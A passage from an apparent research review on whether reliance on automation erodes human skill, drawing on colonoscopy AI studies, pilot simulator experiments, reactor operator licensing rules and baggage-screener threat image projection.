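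Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a similar idea, which they call "skill reallocation", in a letter published under the same title as the study. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, such as exposing more of the bowel lining. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool is absent or misleading. They recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling periods of work without it.

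It is plausible that the doctors reallocated their attention, but the Polish data include no measure of what they attended to instead. Reallocation would also do little to help a patient who has a colonoscopy without AI.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied to this and two other letters in the same issue. They described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to determine whether the effect is real. They agreed with one correspondent that the decline might have been larger if they had counted sessile serrated lesions, which take more mental effort to detect.

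For a possible mechanism, Budzyń and colleagues point to an eye-tracking experiment by Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*. Twenty-one participants, ten of them novices, watched 29 short colonoscopy videos twice, at least three weeks apart, once with the detection software's boxes and once without. Seventeen of the videos contained a polyp, and the other 12 contained only false alarms by the software.

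Participants' eyes travelled a median of 233 cm per video with the boxes, compared with 249 cm without them. In the videos with no polyp, where people would normally keep searching, the median fell from 369 cm to 330 cm. Participants also mistook normal tissue for a polyp more often with the boxes (a median of six times, compared with four). They found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps with or without the boxes, and were no faster with them. Troya and colleagues suspect that people were waiting for a box to appear.

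That shows how people search while the software is running, but not whether they keep searching less once it is off, as the Polish result would require. Participants also found nearly every polyp, so the videos were too easy to reveal whether the shorter search did any harm.

Separate evidence indicates that where doctors look affects what they find. *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, from the American Gastroenterological Association, describes a randomized trial in which a screen-mounted tracker followed the doctor's gaze during withdrawal, with the outer parts of the picture as the areas of interest. Doctors found an adenoma in 53.3% of patients with this guidance and in 39.2% without it, and took about the same time. A narrower search could therefore plausibly lower the detection rate. But a habit of looking mostly at the middle of the screen is much easier to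 correct than a lost ability to recognise an adenoma.

### Three years at a Japanese centre

The first study to report no decline, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed doctors for much longer. It covered January 2021 to December 2023 at a single Japanese centre. The centre installed detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms, so the same doctors worked both with and without the software. Okumura and colleagues then matched patients in the two groups on their recorded characteristics, which left 2,356 in each.

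The researchers tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total of how far each result was above or below an expected level. A lasting change in performance changes the slope of the total. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before they had the AI software improved over time, even in procedures without it. Doctors who started below 25% showed no significant change in procedures without it.

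*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial in the same journal, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors. That seems too strong because the study had no group of doctors who never used the software. Three years of ordinary experience might have produced the improvement, or hidden any harm from the software. The editorial notes that the research team included developers of the system.

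The software may have taught the better doctors something. Colonoscopists seldom find out that they have missed an adenoma, but the software can correct them by drawing a box around a polyp they were about to miss. An affirming assistant doesn't give this kind of correction, so even solid evidence that detection software leaves skill intact would be only weak evidence that affirming assistants do too.

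In February 2026, the journal published an exchange about the results. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that doctors had found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer in the group without the software. They suggested that the software distracts doctors from serious lesions by drawing attention to trivial ones. This harm would occur while the software is in use, so it isn't direct evidence of deskilling.

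Okumura's team confirmed the differences in *Reply to Henry and East*. The rates were 1.8% without the software and 0.7% with it for invasive cancers, and 4.6% and 3.0% for high-grade adenomas, whose cells are more abnormal. But they noted that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers without the software and 16 with it, and 79 and 72 high-grade adenomas. They also said the cancers, which averaged 20.6 mm across, were too large for a doctor to need help seeing them. They thought it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in some way the matching had missed.

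The percentages do not match the counts if each percentage is a share of 2,356 patients. Thirty-one cancers would be 1.3% and 79 high-grade adenomas would be 3.4%. The percentages may instead be shares of all the lesions found, in which case the extra small adenomas doctors found with the software would make serious lesions look rarer. By the counts alone, the difference in high-grade adenomas is negligible. A gap in cancers as large as 31 to 16 would arise by chance about one time in 25.

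The team's explanation is sensible, but it raises a problem for their own study. If the matching left one group with more cancers to find, it may also have left the groups with different numbers of ordinary adenomas.

### Before, during and after in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they used the software, while they used it, and after they stopped, in that order. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Seven were inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. Yuichi Mori is also an author of the Polish study.

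The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway's national registry uses this measure instead of the adenoma detection rate because it doesn't require a laboratory to examine the tissue.

| Found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before | With the software | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% (216/678) | 39.5% (257/651) | 36.3% (173/476) |
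| Experienced doctors | 28.3% (304/1,075) | 26.7% (291/1,088) | 27.2% (284/1,045) |

The software clearly helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their odds of finding a polyp hardly changed between the first and last phases, after Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). Three of them had a higher rate at the end than at the start, and three had a lower one. Neither odds ratio accounts for differences between patients.

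The result for the inexperienced doctors is hard to interpret. An average of about 17 months separated their first-phase and last-phase procedures, and trainees would normally improve in that time, so a flat result could hide some lost learning. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Another study of beginners is more encouraging, though it included only six doctors. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked at how the doctors performed independently after their training. Those who had trained with detection software did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. With so few doctors, the difference could easily come from who happened to be in each group.

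### Why the results differ

The experienced Norwegian doctors are the fairest comparison for the Polish ones. The confidence interval for their odds ratio excludes 0.69, the Polish estimate, so the Norwegian study was probably large enough to detect a decline of that size. But the Polish interval extends to 0.89, well inside the Norwegian one. If the two outcomes are comparable, odds ratios this far apart would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the true effect were the same in both countries. A modest decline, with an odds ratio of around 0.85, would be compatible with both studies, so they may disagree less than their opposite conclusions suggest.

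Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their performance without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any decline might therefore fade once doctors stop using the software. The Norwegian final phase also lasted for months, so averaging over it could have hidden a brief dip at the start. A temporary decline would fit a change in habits better than a loss of skill.

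The Japanese results fit this explanation less well, because those doctors also alternated between working with and without the software for three years. They may have got worse in the first few weeks and then levelled off, which would be hard to see in a trend that began after the software arrived.

The amount of exposure doesn't explain the difference, since the experienced Norwegian doctors performed about 180 colonoscopies each with the software, several times the Polish average. How much they relied on it might matter more. Their detection rate didn't rise while they had it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it. Any who paid it little attention would have had no reason to search less carefully because of it.

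The choice of outcome could matter too. If doctors who are used to AI start to overlook very small adenomas, this would show up in the Polish measure but not in the Norwegian one, which excludes anything under 5 mm. The flat rate of advanced adenomas in Poland is consistent with this. The Norwegian measure also relies on doctors to estimate each polyp's size, and they vary considerably in how they do it.

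Baseline skill seems the least promising explanation. In Japan, the doctors with high initial detection rates improved the most, while in Poland, the centres with high initial rates declined the most. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* says that the Polish decline was especially marked among less experienced doctors, but every doctor in the Polish study was highly experienced.

On balance, the three studies give some reason to suspect a small or temporary decline in performance without AI, but little reason to think that a few months of AI support destroys an expert's ability to see adenomas.

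### Cancer specialists who felt their judgment slipping

Doctors might notice a change in themselves before it affects their results. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists as evidence that productivity gains came with a "gradual erosion of expertise". The original study, *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026), measured less than this description suggests.

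Ehsan and colleagues studied the introduction of an AI system that drafts radiation treatment plans at a North American hospital group. Their 42 participants were radiation oncologists, medical physicists, hospital administrators and dosimetrists (the specialists who work out how to deliver the dose). Over 12 months, the researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which participants thought aloud while working.

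Planning became 15% faster, but within a few months some participants were uneasy. One senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." A dosimetrist who used to draft three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower or less skilled at planning manually.

The most direct check was an informal exercise in one workshop, where the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without AI. They managed it, but took longer than they used to and felt uncomfortable. This suggests slower work, though in very few people, and isn't evidence that they had become worse at recognising a bad plan. Ehsan and colleagues observed no errors in the early months, when the dosimetrists were already considering fewer alternatives.

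These accounts are still useful because they describe changes that a detection rate does not measure, such as approving plans more quickly or considering fewer alternatives. But people are not reliable judges of their own skill, and may feel rusty while performing as well as ever or decline without noticing.

### Skill, effort and the number of lesions

The colonoscopy studies did score performance, but the detection rate in routine patients depends on at least two things: the share of patients who have an adenoma, and the share of those patients in whom the doctor finds one. If 40% of patients have an adenoma and doctors find one in 71% of those patients, the detection rate is 0.40 × 0.71, or 28.4%. The rate falls to 22.4% if doctors find an adenoma in only 56% of the patients who have one. It also falls to 22.4% if doctors perform exactly as before but only 31.5% of later patients have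 an adenoma.

Randomly staggering the dates on which centres introduce AI would make it easier to rule out a change in the patients, but it would not separate skill from effort. To find an adenoma, a doctor must look long enough and widely enough for it to appear on the screen and be noticed, and must also recognise it. Withdrawal times and eye-tracking in routine procedures would help separate effort from skill, though neither measures how hard the doctor is concentrating.

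The rate also counts only hits, so a doctor could raise it by removing every doubtful bump. Laboratory results would reveal many of these false alarms, but routine records don't show how many adenomas the doctor missed, so researchers can't use them to calculate sensitivity (d′).

Videos like those of Troya and colleagues would let researchers hold the number of lesions constant. Doctors could watch two comparable sets, one before they start using AI and the other after several months of using it, with the AI's boxes turned off both times. Every doctor would see the same known polyps and the same stretches of normal bowel, so researchers could count both hits and false alarms. The videos would need to be harder than Troya's, and they would not test how doctors handle the camera, which determines how much of the bowel they see. Doctors who know they are being tested would also probably try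 harder than they do at the end of a busy clinic. If they did well on the videos while their detection rate in routine patients fell, that would point towards reduced effort, poorer camera handling or a change in the patients, rather than a lost ability to recognise adenomas.

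## Airline pilots and reactor operators: required practice and regular tests

In a flight simulator, every pilot can fly the same approach in the same weather with the same planted faults, so researchers avoid the colonoscopy studies' problem of changing patients. They have used simulators to test what airline pilots can still do without cockpit automation after years of relying on it. Regulators have had to decide how much practice and testing to require of pilots and reactor operators, who may need some of their skills only in an emergency.

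### What pilots kept and what they lost

In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at cognitive tasks such as recalling procedures, keeping track of position and recognising abnormal situations. Today's airline pilots, by contrast, fly all the time but leave much of the work to machines.

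In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 American airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that tells the pilot which control inputs to make, turned off.

The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. During the arrival, with the flight director and automatic throttle off, they missed seven of 48 speed targets and five of 48 altitude targets, compared with four and one on autopilot. These differences were not statistically significant. When pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away, they made more speed errors flying by hand with both systems on (12 of 32) than with both off (two of 32). Some of the errors may therefore have come from mixing manual and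 automatic control.

Pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally keeps track of the route. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no navigation errors. None of the 16 practised this kind of navigation, although all had trained in it thoroughly at the start of their careers.

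Casner and colleagues also secretly switched off the system that would have alerted the pilots to instrument failures, then made three instruments fail. This was the closest the experiment came to testing error detection.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lagging altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
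| Skewed heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| False airspeed readings | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Nearly every pilot noticed each fault without an alert, but they were weaker at responding to it. In the first two cases, a working instrument was available elsewhere in the cockpit, but about a third of the pilots didn't look at it. All five who skipped this check in the altimeter case strayed from their altitude. Someone reviewing a report could likewise sense that a number looks odd and not check it.

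It is harder to say whether the pilots had lost any skill, because Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for them and no comparison group that had flown without automation. Pilots in a simulator also expect faults, and nobody counted how often they suspected an instrument that was working. The case for a loss is stronger for navigation, which the pilots had been trained in and then stopped practising, than for diagnosing faults, where three of the 16 said they hadn't had much training to begin with.

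Every couple of minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (r = 0.76). Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who stop following what the automation is doing lose the skills it replaces. If they are right, people can keep a skill by actively supervising the machine. But a simpler explanation is that these pilots did worse because they weren't paying attention that day, so the result again doesn't separate lost skill from reduced effort.

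The contrast between handling and thinking fits a 1998 review of skill-decay studies by Arthur, Bennett and colleagues. As Gan and Gan summarise it, the review found that unused skills fade faster when a task is cognitive or demands accuracy than when it is physical. Finding errors in written work is cognitive and demands accuracy, so it is probably one of the skills that fade faster. However, the review concerns skills people stopped using. An analyst whose assistant praises every draft still writes the drafts, so the finding applies directly only to the checking that the analyst gives up.

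### Recent practice and steadier flying

Several studies have examined whether pilots who practise more fly better by hand. For *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009), Ebbatson had 66 Boeing 737 pilots fly an instrument approach in a simulator with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. Pilots who had flown more manual approaches in the previous month held their airspeed more steadily (r = −0.436, adjusted for total flying hours). Total hours did not correlate significantly with any performance measure.

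A correlation of that size accounts for about a fifth of the variation between pilots. It was the strongest of a dozen significant correlations that Ebbatson found among a large set of measures, so it may be somewhat inflated. Pilots also partly choose how often to fly by hand, and those who are good at it may do it more, so skill could lead to practice rather than the reverse.

Pilots have less choice about how many landings they make, because the number depends heavily on whether they fly short or long routes. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) used this difference in *Flying the Needles* to study 126 randomly selected pilots. Each flew a manual approach in a simulator, and the long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school did.

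*Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a later analysis of the same flights, reports that the short-haul pilots had made about 16 landings each in the previous 30 days, while the long-haul first officers had averaged 2.4 and the long-haul captains 3.5. Age is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the fleets, because the short-haul captains were older than the long-haul first officers (43 years on average, against 36). The type of aircraft is a more serious problem, because the short-haul pilots flew an Airbus A320 simulator and the long-haul pilots flew one for the larger A340. Haslbeck and colleagues argue that Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but acknowledge that the aircraft could account for some of the gap.

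The full title of the 2016 paper attributes the erosion of skill to flight deck automation. The comparison cannot establish that, because both fleets were highly automated. The difference was that the short-haul pilots landed more often. If the comparison is sound, it is evidence that a lack of practice weakens hand-flying, whatever causes that lack.

Pilots who say they practise may also lack skill. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots performed five basic manoeuvres without automation. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, reports that 80% of them said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Their average scores still ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, where the official standard was 4. They may have exaggerated how much they practised. They may also have practised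 with the flight director on, which would have done little to prepare them for a test without it.

These studies of recent practice all measured how precisely pilots flew, which seems to be the part of the job that declines least without practice. None tested whether recent practice helps pilots recognise a failed instrument.

### Practising the right thing

Casner and colleagues found that the seven pilots who at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training handled the failures in the study no better than the other nine. The groups were too small to rule out a benefit. But Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures, which would leave pilots no better prepared for others.

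An earlier experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) supports this. They presented pilots with abnormal events both in the scripted form common in airline training and in less predictable circumstances closer to a real flight. They concluded that what pilots learn from scripted training may not carry over well. Similarly, the process-control trainees described earlier who learned to distrust the aid's alarms did not become more sceptical of its diagnoses.

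Refresher training can also take place off the job. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 meta-analysis of medical education in which simulation with deliberate practice outperformed traditional clinical training for specific skills. They caution that designed exercises may not reproduce the range of cases found in routine work. Reviewers of written work would therefore need to practise on documents with many kinds of error, mixed with sound ones, without being told in advance what to look for.

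### Encouragement without measurement

In January 2013, after an analysis of flight data had found more manual handling errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert. *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, in training and on ordinary flights when the workload was low, but did not specify how much. Later that year, the FAA issued a binding rule that added manual manoeuvres, such as recovering from a stall and flying without reliable airspeed readings, to simulator training. Airlines had until 2019 to comply.

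The inspector general's auditors then reported that the FAA could not determine how often pilots flew by hand and had not checked whether its alert had led them to do so more often. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but had no industry-wide analysis to support the figure.

The auditors also visited nine randomly selected airlines. Two analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged hand-flying under normal conditions. One of these restricted it to "low-threat" environments, and senior managers there said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them. Pilots across the industry may have been getting enough practice anyway, but neither the FAA nor most of these airlines could tell.

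Official tests did not fill the gap, because they allowed pilots to use varying levels of automation. A pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to reduce the chance of a mistake. A pilot can therefore pass without showing much of how they would fly if the autopilot failed. Even passing a test that includes manual flying may be weak evidence of skill. All of Ebbatson's pilots had just passed their annual licence check, yet an examiner rated 22% of them as tolerable but notably weak on the manual approach.

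The Office of Inspector General recommended standards for judging whether pilots get enough training to maintain their manual skills. The FAA agreed and replied that its 2013 rule already met the recommendation. The auditors left the recommendation open because the FAA hadn't explained how it knew the rule's new requirements would be sufficient.

The FAA has continued to encourage practice. In *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), it said that airlines' policies should permit and encourage manual flying, but advised against quotas, such as ten hours a month, "unless based on scientific evidence". In *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular with no legal force, it said that every pilot should be fully capable of flying manually and that airlines should identify suitable opportunities to practise.

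The FAA's caution about quotas is reasonable, because the studies suggest that more practice goes with better flying but don't show how many hours are enough. Pilots could also end up flying by hand in bad conditions to meet a quota. But the evidence needed to set a sensible quota will never accumulate unless someone records how often pilots fly by hand.

According to Gan and Gan, American airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in their type of aircraft within the past 90 days. The long-haul pilots in *Flying the Needles* worked for a European airline, but at their recent rate they would have made between 7 and 11 landings in 90 days, at least twice the American minimum. They still flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. The minimum may be enough for safe flying, but it is probably too low to keep pilots' hand-flying skills at their best.

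### Minimum shifts in nuclear control rooms

American reactor operators face stricter rules, which Gan and Gan also summarise. To keep a licence active, an operator must perform the job on at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts (56 or 60 hours) every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming normal duty. Every licensed operator must also pass an operating test each year. Their continuing training includes annual practice with specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

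Regular shifts presumably keep reactor operators familiar with their plant, but most shifts are uneventful, so an operator could meet the minimum without ever diagnosing a serious fault. Simulated emergencies give operators practice at this. The annual test can catch a decline in skill that the other requirements failed to prevent, and supervision gives operators who have been away a chance to regain their skills before they work without it.

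Requiring a minimum amount of practice is sensible, and it addresses Bainbridge's concern about operators who rarely use the skills they need in an emergency, but the existence of the requirement isn't evidence that it works. The studies of pilots link practice to skill among people who happened to practise different amounts, which is some reason to expect a minimum to help. To show that it helps, researchers would need to compare the unaided performance of similar operators with and without the requirement, or before and after it took effect. Gan and Gan say that none of the evidence they review isolates the effect of a change in practice on later unaided detection.

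High pass rates on the annual test would not show that the minimum shifts maintain operators' skills either, because operators could also pass thanks to simulator training, their original education, or an easy test. It would be more informative to compare operators who had just missed the minimum, tested before they began their supervised hours, with operators who had just met it. Even then, whatever kept the first group away from the control room, such as illness or a desk job, might have affected their performance.

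For people who use an affirming assistant, the annual test is probably the most relevant part. They may already do plenty of work, so requiring a minimum number of hours would add little. A test on cases with known answers could give them the correction that the assistant doesn't, as long as they learn afterwards which errors they missed.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker reserves

Gan and Gan use a model to explain why an organisation might let its staff's skill decline even if nobody is careless. The organisation chooses how much practice and training to pay for by weighing the cost against the harm from missed errors. Practice is expensive because staff check work more slowly by hand than with the automated system. In the model, skill fades by 15% per period unless practice or training restores it.

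The result depends on how much staff skill adds when the checker already performs well. The model measures skill in units of d′², above the small sensitivity people have without specialised training, and fixes false alarms at 5%. In the earlier simulation, staff skill ends up at 0.48 in the organisation with the best checker and 5.12 in the one with the weakest. Putting both skill levels into the model's formula, with the best checker and with no checker, shows why the first organisation doesn't pay for more skill.

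| Staff skill | Errors caught with the best checker working | Errors caught with no checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% |
| 5.12 | 99.9% | 75.0% |

Increasing skill more than tenfold adds only 0.6 percentage points while the checker works, but more than 53 points when it fails. Because failures are fairly rare, the organisation with the best checker drops routine practice altogether and keeps only a little training.

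Over a long history in which the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors overall, and the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. But during the interruptions, the first misses 41.3% and the second 23.0%. The first organisation's detection rate starts to recover as soon as the checker fails, rising from 21.5% to 62.6% after five periods and 71.5% after ten. Whether the initial weakness is acceptable depends on how much damage a missed error can do during the recovery.

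An organisation can catch more errors during an interruption by having its reviewers object more readily. If it tolerates false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%, the same staff catch 50.6% of errors at the start of the interruption. It could also require in advance that staff have enough skill to catch at least half of all errors without the checker. This would raise costs by about 15% for the organisation with the best checker and by nothing for the one with the weakest, which already has enough skill.

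All of these figures were modelled rather than observed, and they depend on Gan and Gan's assumption that human skill and the checker are largely substitutes. If skilled people benefit more from a good checker than unskilled people do, a better checker might give an organisation more reason to train its staff.

### The cost of waiting for retraining

Retraining people only after the checker fails can be too late, as Gan and Gan show with a simple calculation. Suppose an organisation needs a skill level of 1, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. The staff must then handle the present period and the next three with the skill they already have.

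If they start at 1, their skill falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729. They meet the requirement in the first period and fail it in the next three. To finish the fourth period at 1, they need to start at 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372. From there, their skill falls to about 1.235, then 1.111, then 1.

The reserve therefore has to be about 37% larger than the requirement. In general, if a share q of skill survives each period and training takes L periods, the starting level must be the required level divided by q^(L − 1). With a 15% loss per period instead of 10%, the starting level would be about 1.63 times the required level.

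These numbers are also hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that no earlier training is about to take effect and that checking by hand during the interruption does nothing to maintain skill. The second assumption seems pessimistic, since people would suddenly get a lot of practice. The organisation would also need less of a reserve if the checker came back sooner or if decisions could be postponed. To apply the formula, the organisation would have to measure its own staff's skill and how fast they lose it. Gan and Gan propose doing this through repeated tests without the checker.

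Another assumption of the model is that the organisation knows how good its checker is. If it mistook an assistant that approves everything for the best checker in the simulation, it would let its staff's skill fall to 0.48. By the same formula, reviewers who ignored the assistant would then catch only 21.5% of errors, even while the assistant was running normally. With no outage to reveal the problem, the organisation would have no obvious reason to start retraining.

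## Airport baggage screeners: planted threats as test and training

Reactor operators take an operating test once a year, but many airports test their baggage screeners while they work. Screeners inspect X-ray images of bags for guns, knives and bombs, which almost never appear, so software plants images of them. The airport knows exactly where the planted threats are, whereas the colonoscopy researchers could not know how many adenomas a patient had.

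### How the software plants and scores a threat

Airports test and train screeners with threat image projection. The software picks an X-ray image of a prohibited item from a library and superimposes it at a random position on the scan of a real passenger's bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that it does this for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and immediately learns whether the software planted one. If it did, the screener inspects the bag again without the planted image; if not, staff examine the bag. A screener who doesn't respond to a planted image in time gets a message saying they missed it.

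A screener's score is the hit rate, the share of planted images they detect. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

False alarms are much harder to count. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, point out that a screener who stops a bag with no planted image may have found a real weapon. Many other stopped bags break a minor rule, such as the limit on liquids. The system in the study also kept no record of the harmless bags that screeners correctly let through. Across 333 screeners, the estimated rate of alarms on bags with no planted image ranged from 0% to 19%, which suggests that some raised alarms far more readily than others. A high hit rate may therefore reflect a readiness to raise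 alarms rather than skill at detecting weapons.

Screeners of checked luggage often work out of sight of the passengers, so the software can show them images of entire bags that aren't there. Half of the planted bags in Hofer and Schwaninger's second study were harmless, so flagging one was definitely a false alarm. An airport can calculate sensitivity (d′) from the hit rate and the false alarm rate.

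### How many images a reliable score takes

Reliability here means the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners. A common minimum is 0.7, or 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener.

Hofer and Schwaninger estimated the reliability of hit rates by comparing each screener's rate on odd and even days. For cabin bags, the two rates correlated at only 0.33 even after seven months, largely because nearly all screeners detected almost every threat. For checked bags, where the images were harder, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six.

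Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million responses to planted images by 728 cabin-bag screeners at a European airport over four years. They found that a standard formula predicts how reliability grows with the number of images. Raising it from r₁ to r₂ takes k times as many images, where

k = r₂(1 − r₁) / [r₁(1 − r₂)]

Raising the reliability of a screener's score from 0.7 to 0.9 takes nearly four times as many planted images. In the first half-year, a screener had to see 93 images for a reliability of 0.7 and 357 for 0.9. By the last half-year, those numbers had doubled to 189 and 728, because average hit rates had risen and screeners' scores had bunched together near the top. No screener saw 728 images in that half-year. The software planted a threat in 2.9% of bags, so even seeing 93 images meant screening about 3,200 bags.

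A score can be reliable enough to rank people but too imprecise to show that one of them has changed. If a screener's true hit rate stays at 80%, their scores on 100 images now and another 100 in a year will differ by more than 11 percentage points about one time in 20 by chance.

Buser and colleagues also checked whether the scores predict detection of real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to get prohibited items through screening in their bags, and the screeners caught 79%. The odds of catching the item were nearly 50% higher for a screener whose planted-image score was one standard deviation higher. The scores are useful for comparing screeners, but they overstate how many real threats people catch, since hit rates were higher on planted images. Some of those images have visible flaws that reveal they are fake. In a study Buser and colleagues cite, *How Realistic Is Threat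 Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners found about a third of the images unrealistic.

### Why people miss rare threats

One reason for planting threats is that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 laboratory search task by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

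Professionals show the same effect. Godwin (2009) found it in working airport screeners in a doctoral thesis, and Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found it in expert mammographers in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. The mammographers missed 30% of a set of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancer was common, according to the news summary *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Those in the test may also have tried harder because they knew they were being tested, so rarity might not explain the whole gap.

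The best summary of the laboratory evidence is a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. It covers 62 comparisons between searches in which 1% to 30% of images contained a target and searches in which about half did. When targets were rare, people's criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher, meaning they wanted much more evidence before reporting a target. Sensitivity did not differ significantly. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in criterion, so the average may be inflated, but the criterion almost certainly rises when targets are rare.

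People also give up sooner when targets are rare. *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) concluded that rarity affects both how much evidence people need to call an object a target and how long they search before answering that there is none. Eye-tracking studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that people look at fewer objects per image when targets are rare.

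People can search less without losing sensitivity, possibly because someone who looks at fewer objects has fewer chances both to find a gun and to mistake a hairdryer for one. Hits and false alarms would then fall together, and a steady d′ wouldn't guarantee that a reviewer is still putting in the same effort.

Most attempts to fix the problem have failed. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including pairing searchers and forcing them to answer more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into long stretches of rare targets without feedback. This also increased false alarms. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, describes a similar test on newly trained airport screeners. They detected banned items better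 when the items were common, and the improvement carried over when the items became rare again. The bursts probably made people more willing to flag an item without making them better at recognising a weapon.

*Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* tested a later remedy that changes the question. In its three experiments, people had to pick out the object most similar to a target in every image, whether or not a target was there. The low-prevalence effect shrank dramatically without any training, which is further evidence that people were already able to spot rare targets. A reviewer might likewise do better if asked for the weakest step in a report than if asked whether it contains an error, though these experiments did not involve reports.

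Caruso and colleagues found that rarity shifted the criterion about one standard deviation further when people learned after every image whether they were right, although the estimate is imprecise. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. An assistant that approves every draft gives similar feedback, but its approval is often wrong. If reading documents resembles searching images in this respect, months of such approval could plausibly make errors seem rarer than they are, and so make a user more reluctant to object.

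### Measurement, motivation and practice

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) plants threat images to monitor how well screeners identify prohibited items, to keep screeners attentive, and to keep their skills sharp on items they rarely see, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

These purposes conflict. A good measurement resembles ordinary work and teaches screeners nothing, whereas good practice includes many threats and immediate feedback. Motivation depends on screeners knowing that they are being scored, which may itself improve their performance. The TSA's covert tests had a related problem. When a contractor repeated them at 40 airports in 2015, screeners did worse than they had in tests run by local staff. Officials suspected that the local tests hadn't stayed secret, and one small airport had trouble finding role players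 its screeners wouldn't recognise.

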